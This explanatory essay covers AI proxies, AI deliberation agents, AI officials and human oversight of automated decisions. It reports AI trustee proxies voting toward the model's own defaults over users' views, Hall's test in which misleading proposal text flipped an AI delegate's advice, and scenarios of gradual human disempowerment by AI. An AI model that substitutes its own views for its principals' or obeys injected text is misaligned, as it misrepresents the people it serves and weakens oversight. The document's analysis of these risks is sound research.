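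U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

If the tax gives Ben 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while no tax gives him 60 and then 50 in each later one, the trustee's vote depends on α, which sets how much the future counts. At α = 1 the future counts fully, and the trustee votes yes because Ben's total is 340 with the tax and 310 without it. At α = 0.5, the weighted totals are 98 with the tax and 108 without it, so the trustee votes no. The researchers also tried a simpler method with one short-term and one long-term score.

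They then compared the votes with each model's default position, which is how it voted when it represented no one. On disputed issues such as immigration, trustees that gave most weight to the long term matched the model's default position more often than delegates did.

| | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
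| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The default positions tended to be liberal, so the change affected some people much more than others. The match rose from 19% to 62% for imaginary Republicans but fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000.

Trustees did better on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change. Support for limiting carbon emissions was 75% among delegates and nearly 100% among trustees. Fulay and colleagues think trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but more biased ones on disputed questions. But the models' default positions matched the experts' on every settled question, so the trustees may have moved towards the default on both kinds of question without using better judgement on either. Testing this would require questions on which the model's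 default is wrong. Because the voters were imaginary, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their views correctly or whether the trustees served their interests.

### Sending an agent to deliberate

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of their users. When Low, Duys and colleagues described it in *HABERMOLT* in May 2026, it had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

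Each agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a text file, its memory. It looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user. It writes an opinion from its memory, reads the other opinions and may propose a statement for everyone. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. When someone adds a statement, the website places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents next update. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and the website then recalculates the result.

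A user can also ask for an interview about a particular topic before the agent writes anything. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means no measured difference.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| From memory, by agents that users ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
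| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

The opinions that agents wrote without their users were more alike than those based on interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions, and agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote equally similar ones. But the comparison rests on only 33 interviews, and people who ask for an interview may have more unusual views to begin with.

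An AI agent's interview questions can themselves bias a person's answers. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, Cooperative AI Foundation, July 2026) gives the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards the ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

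The winning statements tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using two language models as judges. Habermolt's method produced the statements closest to the agents' opinions, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated these statements much less representative, and the other rated them only slightly less so.

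Users are supposed to catch their agents' mistakes, but of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. Correcting an agent's memory changes only what it writes in future, so the user has to find and fix each old opinion by hand. Users also have more to check as their agents do more for them. Low and Duys warn that an agent nobody corrects comes to reflect the company that built its model. They still think such agents are useful where organisers would otherwise consult nobody, because bringing people together costs too much.

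### How small errors add up

A group of proxies can misrepresent its users even if each user is fairly happy with their own proxy. Suppose five residents rate their support for a bypass from 0 to 100 and vote yes if it is above 50. The model behind their proxies has a default rating of 70, and each proxy's rating is a fifth of the way from its user's rating to that default.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Eve | Result |
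|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's own view | 10 | 30 | 48 | 70 | 90 | No, 3–2 |
| Proxy's view | 22 | 38 | 52 | 70 | 86 | Yes, 3–2 |

No proxy is off by more than 12 points, and Chloe, whose vote decides the result, would see an error of four. But the errors all shift positions towards 70, so they don't cancel out as independent errors largely would in a large group. They also shrink the gap between the most distant residents from 80 points to 64, which makes the village look less divided than it is. A resident who checks only their own proxy can't see either effect.

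Views can also disappear when proxies leave them out. If one resident in fifty opposes the bypass because of a rare orchid, but her proxy writes about traffic like all the others, nobody will discuss the orchid, even though her proxy votes as she would.

Flechtner's results suggest this loss is hard to repair with better instructions. Across 1,980 discussions among five LLM agents, on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had considered, the agents' views were about a third as diverse as people's. People's views usually move closer together in such discussions, but the agents' moved apart. Giving the agents personas did not make them behave like people. These agents didn't represent real individuals, so a proxy that has interviewed its user may do better. Flechtner accepts language models as tools that help people deliberate, but not as deliberators.

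### Voting for people who stay away

Proxies might still help when people would otherwise not vote. Low turnout distorts a result if nonvoters want different things from voters. *Generative AI voting*, whose final version appeared in February 2026, tested whether AI proxies could correct this distortion. Much of its evidence comes from a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents chose which local projects the city should fund.

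The researchers removed the ballots of voters who resembled typical non-voters because they had little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. They then replaced some of these ballots with ones that a language model had filled in from a description of the voter, and measured how much closer this brought the result to the original.

How well the proxies worked depended on the voting rule. Suppose ten voters have £10,000 to spend. Six want a playground and new benches, at £5,000 each, and four want bicycle racks for £4,000. The usual rule funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, so the six get both their projects and the four get nothing. The method of equal shares gives each voter £1,000, which they can spend only on projects they support. The six can then afford only one of their projects, and the four can pay for the racks.

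Proxies restored more of the original result under two proportional rules, equal shares and Phragmén's, than under the usual rule. They also restored more when they stood in for likely non-voters than for voters picked at random. The largest gain came from proxies for 94 of 126 voters with little political interest, which recovered up to 50% more of the lost result than proxies for random voters.

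This is surprising because the AI ballots matched the real ones poorly, scoring under 6% in Aarau on *Generative AI voting*'s measure of how well two choices match. The voting rule explains part of the success, because under equal shares a cheap project needs few supporters and usually wins no matter who votes. Even when 80% of the voters stayed away and had no proxies, 84% of the original winners still won. Replacing the missing ballots with random ones would help show how much the proxies add.

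The "absent" voters had all voted, so the researchers knew what they wanted. Real non-voters may be harder to predict. The researchers don't recommend replacing people who choose not to vote, and they want proxies to serve only until those people take part themselves.

### AI in shareholder votes

Companies let shareholders vote on matters such as directors' pay, and investment firms cast thousands of these votes for their clients. Many of these firms follow the recommendations of two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, which together have over 90% of the market. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, says that JPMorgan is reportedly replacing human advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ, which would help vote $7 trillion of client assets. The bank had published few details when Hall wrote. The system would be a trustee if it applied the bank's view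 of its clients' interests, or a delegate if it applied each client's instructions.

Hall built his own delegate by giving Claude Opus 4.5 a description of his views on how companies should be run. He then asked it about a politically charged proposal to Microsoft's shareholders. It recommended the vote he would have cast, for the same reasons. But when he added misleading text to the proposal, including false claims about who supported it, the delegate changed its recommendation. Hall found that newer models often, but not always, recognise such tricks.

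Hall also wrote instructions that made a model imitate ISS. The model agreed with ISS's real recommendations on more than 90% of 35 proposals, but small changes in the instructions noticeably changed that rate. This version was harder to mislead, though Hall still reversed its advice on one controversial proposal. These were one person's informal tests, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

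Hall expects people who write proposals to start writing for AI readers. If three AI systems advised on most votes, a campaigner could test wordings on them until one worked, instead of persuading thousands of shareholders. He recommends treating an AI delegate as one adviser among several and warning users when a small change of wording reverses its advice.

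## Handing a collective decision to an AI system

A group can let an AI system make a decision for it, instead of using the system as a mediator, which leaves the decision to the group, or as a proxy, which casts one person's vote. Suppose the village hall committee, tired of arguing about repairs, buys a program to plan them. How much power the committee has given away depends on the answers to three questions.

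- Does the program advise or bind? It might suggest a repair for the members to vote on, or it might hire the roofer itself.
- Can the members see its reasons? Without them, they can't tell a good plan from a mistake.
- Can they take the power back? They may have a legal right to switch the program off but nobody left who can plan a repair.

A program that only advises is effectively making the decisions if the members approve whatever it suggests because none of them understands roofs any more.

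### What four real systems could do

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement, the process by which a state buys from companies. Diella had started as an assistant on a government website. Despite Diella's title, the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the system.

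Rama later presented a new purchasing system in a speech published in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* by the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency. Diella is to oversee the technical specifications, price limits and evaluation of bids, while people keep making the decisions. At the time, work on the system was only about to begin. Rama may eventually want to go further. According to the headline of 24 Orë's *Rama*, he is seeking a procurement process run entirely through AI.

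Rama argued that Diella would reduce corruption. But prosecutors have opened a major investigation into the state agency that built it, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, which cites the journalism network OCCRP. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, alleges that Diella is a cover for embezzlement. Whether or not that is true, a purchasing system can't be more trustworthy than the people who control its software.

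Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that it had given an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board. The fund trained it on internal rules and past board decisions. SKAI has more formal power than Diella, but a single vote rarely decides the outcome. On a board of nine that decides by majority, SKAI's vote would be decisive only if the eight human members split four to four. SKAI could have more influence if several directors followed its advice.

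Two older and much simpler systems did far more damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took each person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income was A$26,000, so the calculation gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. She then seemed to have hidden A$13,000, and had to find old payslips to show that she hadn't.

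The government claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It had no legal basis for these debts. It stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, days before a federal court declared one of the debts invalid. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials investigated the applications with the highest scores but couldn't see why they had scored so high. They often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.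 The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

| System | Advise or bind? | Could people see its reasons? | Could they take the power back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | Advises, under current plans | Unclear until the system exists | Yes, the prime minister controls it |
| SKAI | Has one vote on a board | Unclear | Yes, the fund can remove it |
| Robodebt | Bound anyone who couldn't disprove the debt | Rarely | Only after four years and a court case |
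| Dutch risk model | Advised officials on whom to investigate | No | Only after a national scandal |

Neither Robodebt nor the Dutch case involved an advanced system defying its owners. Robodebt used arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand. The Dutch model helped determine who came under suspicion, but officials made the ruinous demands by applying a harsh reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Without the model, officials might have made the same demands of other families.

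### The case for delegation

Supporters often argue from examples such as self-driving cars. They think it is irrational, or even wrong, to keep people in charge if the statistics show that a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes. To extend this argument to a group's decisions, they need four premises: the system decides better by the group's own standard, it is impartial, it can handle more cases than people can, and the group can withdraw its consent.

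Good evidence supports the first premise when a group has one measurable aim. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York judges with an algorithm that predicted which defendants would miss their court dates. In their simulations, the algorithm could have cut missed dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without more missed dates. But a judge may also care about a defendant's children or job, and the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

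Many group decisions have no such measure. The hall committee can check in a few years whether a patch kept the rain out, but no later event will show whether it should have spent the money on the roof or on lower fees. Someone also has to choose the measure, and Robodebt looked like a success for years when judged by the money it claimed.

Using an AI system doesn't guarantee an impartial decision. A program can't take a bribe or favour a relative, but the people who write its instructions can. In its discussion of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, *AI in Government* (2025) locates the danger in "the aims of the people behind" the machines. Applying the same rule to everyone doesn't guarantee impartiality either. Robodebt averaged everyone's income in the same way, which was harmless for people with steady wages but disastrous for people with irregular ones.

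Who gains power from AI also depends on who directs it. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* points out that legislators who use AI mainly to write their party leaders' wishes into law give up power to those leaders. If they use it to hear from more constituents and press for their own positions, they can gain power.

The premise about scale is true, but it creates a difficulty for the other premises. Australian officials had checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand, while Robodebt processed as many as 20,000 a week. If a proper review takes two hours, reviewing every case at that rate would require more than a thousand full-time staff. As a system decides more cases, people can check a smaller share of them, so it becomes harder to know whether the system still decides well.

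Five committee members can easily consent to using an AI system, and can withdraw that consent by voting to cancel the subscription. But the Australians who received false debt notices had never agreed to the scheme. Their government had agreed for them, and withdrawing that consent meant winning an election or a court case. Consent becomes harder to give and withdraw as a group hands over more power. Ruxandra Teslo asks in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) how most of humanity could ever consent to rule by an AI system.

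### Legitimacy, blame and repeated mistakes

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher used the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms shape or make public decisions. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either. So even an algorithm that makes good decisions can undermine legitimacy. Danaher drew on David Estlund's similar objection to rule by experts, which is that being correct does not give someone authority over others.

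Both premises have exceptions. Officials could have explained Robodebt's averaging in one sentence, and people would have seen what was wrong with it. People also accept some decisions that few of them understand, such as a central bank's interest rate. But parliament usually sets the bank's goal and can change the law if the bank fails. Danaher's objection is therefore much stronger against a system that chooses a society's aims than against one that pursues aims people have set and can change.

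A second objection is that nobody may be responsible when a machine goes wrong. In 2004, Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. If a system learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, so blaming them seems unfair. Punishing the program instead is pointless.

Robodebt had no gap of this kind, because officials went ahead without changing the law after government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would require it. The royal commission easily found people to blame, though many of them had blamed one another. SKAI is a better example of what worried Matthias, because a program can't lose its job or be sued for a careless vote, as a human director can. The fund could close the gap by making a named person answer for SKAI's votes, but someone who can't predict or overrule those votes would be only a scapegoat.

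The third objection is that a single system repeats its mistakes everywhere it is used. Suppose a good candidate applies for five jobs, and each employer has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all five reject her is about 1 in 3,000. If they all use the same program, and it makes the same error each time, that chance is 1 in 5. Different AI models often make the same errors too, so using five different products may help less than the employers expect.

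Centralisation also has the advantage that one fix to a shared program helps everyone at once, whereas careless officials have to be corrected one by one. But somebody has to find the mistake and have the power and the will to correct it.

### How a society could lose the power to reverse

The most far-reaching objection is that groups may not be able to take back decisions they hand over. On a small scale, this happens through lost skills. If a benefits office has ten experienced caseworkers and a fifth of those remaining leave each year without replacement, about three are left after five years. The office can still cancel its software contract, but it no longer has enough experienced staff to do the work itself.

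In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen to a whole society without any AI system seizing power.

1. Governments, companies and media serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute. Organisations that replace people gain an advantage, and those that refuse fall behind.
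3. Organisations that need people less have less reason to serve them. People can still vote and shop, but their choices carry less weight.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that depend little on workers or human customers can use their wealth to influence governments, and a government that lives on taxes from AI has less reason to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which often give little attention to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. No one has to choose the outcome, since each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, much as each fisher gains from catching one extra ton of fish.

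One reply is that people would see the danger and stop. If AI systems faithfully served their users, they could warn everyone where events were heading. But a warning doesn't remove competitive pressure. A company may know that universal automation would harm its owners in the long run and still automate because its rivals will. The critics can answer that societies have sometimes solved such problems, for example with laws that limit working hours.

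Another reply is that political power doesn't depend on being useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments protect their pensions. This is a counterexample to a simple version of the argument. It is less reassuring about a future in which nobody's work is needed, because today's pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers who expect to retire one day.

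Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that AI will displace people quickly. In a lecture described in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people who expected AI to displace humanity would have predicted far more joblessness by now, given what today's systems can do. He accepted that he could be wrong, especially if companies run by AI begin to outperform those run by people. His evidence counts against quick displacement but bears less on Kulveit's mechanism, which would have its full effect only once AI could replace people in most roles. That also makes the theory hard to test early, though researchers could watch for its intermediate steps, such as a fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and check whether governments then respond less to public opinion.

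### A machine that always chooses well

Suppose an AI system always picks what the hall committee would choose if its members had all the facts and plenty of time to think. Would the committee still lose anything by letting the system decide?

It might not be clear what the machine should choose. Ana, Ben and Chloe's restaurant rankings form a cycle, and their tastes may stay the same however long they reflect. The machine needs a decision rule to pick a restaurant for them, and different rules can give different results. It could use the rule the friends would choose on reflection, but they may disagree about that too.

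A group's conclusions may also depend on how its members reflect. A committee that hears from a struggling family before reading the surveyor's report might settle on different priorities from one that reads the report first. If both count as careful reflection, the AI system has to choose which priorities to follow.

When a group lets an AI system decide, its members don't work out the answer together, even if there is only one right answer. They don't learn why others care about the issue, and they get no practice at deciding for themselves in case the system fails. Having a say also affects how people judge a decision. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before it was set, others only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who commented too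 late to change the target still thought it fairer than those who couldn't comment.

A defender of the AI system can reply that it already takes this into account, because it will leave to the members any decision they would, on reflection, rather make themselves. But the system still determines which decisions those are. If the members can't overrule it, they have lost their independence, even if they never notice. Whether that loss matters when every outcome is good is a question about values, which making the system more accurate won't settle.

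### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies argued publicly about "handoverism", the idea that humanity should entrust its future to a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people. Teslo reported hearing this idea often in San Francisco. She quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo doubted that anyone could ever confirm that an AI was fully aligned.

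*AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists five visions of a "handover", including "Kemalist AI", "President Claude" and "God", so people who use the word may mean quite different arrangements. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) attacks the assumption that AI will end up running society's institutions. Ball calls this assumption a consensus because people in the industry think the outcome is inevitable, not because they all think it's good.

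On 25 November the news site Axios published a report on the dispute, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to its unnamed sources, some Anthropic employees expected people to give authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control, and thought this would often be the right choice if it could be done safely. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay Amodei had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

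Executives at other companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

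Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. As Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which does not become more acceptable by being efficient. He called letting AI govern a society "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accepted that some such uses might have to slow or stop to protect jobs, and that AI might need limits when it builds the next generation of AI.

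He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", a remark quoted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

Observers disagreed about the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

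The two sides were partly addressing different claims. According to the report, some employees believed humanity should hand over some authority, whereas Amodei rejected surrendering free will. Most of his quoted remarks fit his distinction between tasks and governing, because braking a car or reading a scan is a task. His remark about an economy run by AI fits least well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he had described that economy as one possible future rather than a plan.

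The distinction also becomes harder to apply as systems grow. Calculating one person's benefit debt looks like a task, but doing it for 433,000 people who have no practical way to refuse is a way of governing them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society could lose control through thousands of sensible decisions to automate tasks, without deciding to let AI govern. Amodei's suggested limits on AI that builds AI would address part of this problem.

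The executives' stated positions were closer than their quarrel implied, since Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Mowshowitz objects that this agreement isn't a plan. He thinks every company is trying to build superintelligence without a stable way to keep people in charge of it, and that every alternative to a handover is equally doomed except not building it. The companies' supporters can answer that better monitoring and democratic oversight might be enough, but they haven't yet shown how these would work with systems that people can't understand.

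### Do the safeguards work?

People have proposed more modest protections for the systems that groups can build today, such as a right of appeal. Robodebt had one, and it worked for individuals. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled several times that averaging could not establish a debt. The government didn't challenge his rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have been public, and kept using averaging for everyone else. A successful appeal protects other people only if it forces the authority to review every similar case. Many people never appeal, because they trust the calculation or can't face the paperwork.

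An expiry date ends the system's power after, say, two years unless the group votes to renew it, so the burden of winning a vote falls on supporters rather than opponents. But the vote means little if people can no longer do the job themselves. A benefits office could preserve the skill by giving a random 5% of cases to staff who never see the system's answers. The office could also compare their decisions with the system's.

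A second system can check the first, but it will miss the errors they share. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested a larger version of this check for advanced AI, with trustworthy systems helping people monitor and contain untrustworthy ones. According to Mowshowitz, Barak thinks this will fail on the current path unless something limits the pace of progress. The research group Apollo Research wants AI companies to tell governments how much of their research they have automated, so that a handover can't happen unnoticed.

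The most common safeguard is a person who can veto the system's decisions. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed system seem safer than it is.

Much of the evidence supports him. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a computer that was usually right about when to act. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students who relied on it noticed 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. Officials behave similarly. In Poland, job centre staff changed fewer than 1% of the categories that a program assigned to unemployed people. In Catalonia, prison staff departed from a program's risk rating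 in about 3% of cases.

A low override rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are failing, because an excellent system would seldom need correcting. But if a system is wrong in ten cases out of a hundred and reviewers overrule it in three, they leave at least seven mistakes uncorrected.

In other settings, people often overrule machines. Kentucky began to require risk scores for bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson found that if judges had followed the accompanying recommendations, 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without paying bail, but only 29% were. The judges weren't necessarily right to overrule the recommendations. Kleinberg's results suggest that judges can often do worse than a prediction, and letting a reviewer overrule a machine can also allow the reviewer's own prejudices to affect the decision.

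Reviewers can sometimes tell a bad recommendation from a good one. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores calls about possible child neglect, and a fault made some of its scores wrong for a time. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that call workers were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The workers had evidence of their own, because they had talked to the callers and could look up the family's records, while the Dutch officials had only a score with no reasons attached.

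A group can test its reviewers by planting errors among the items they check. Airports slip images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners watch, and count how many the screeners catch. A benefits office could mix wrong recommendations into the ones its staff review, as long as it stopped the wrong ones before they reached a claimant.
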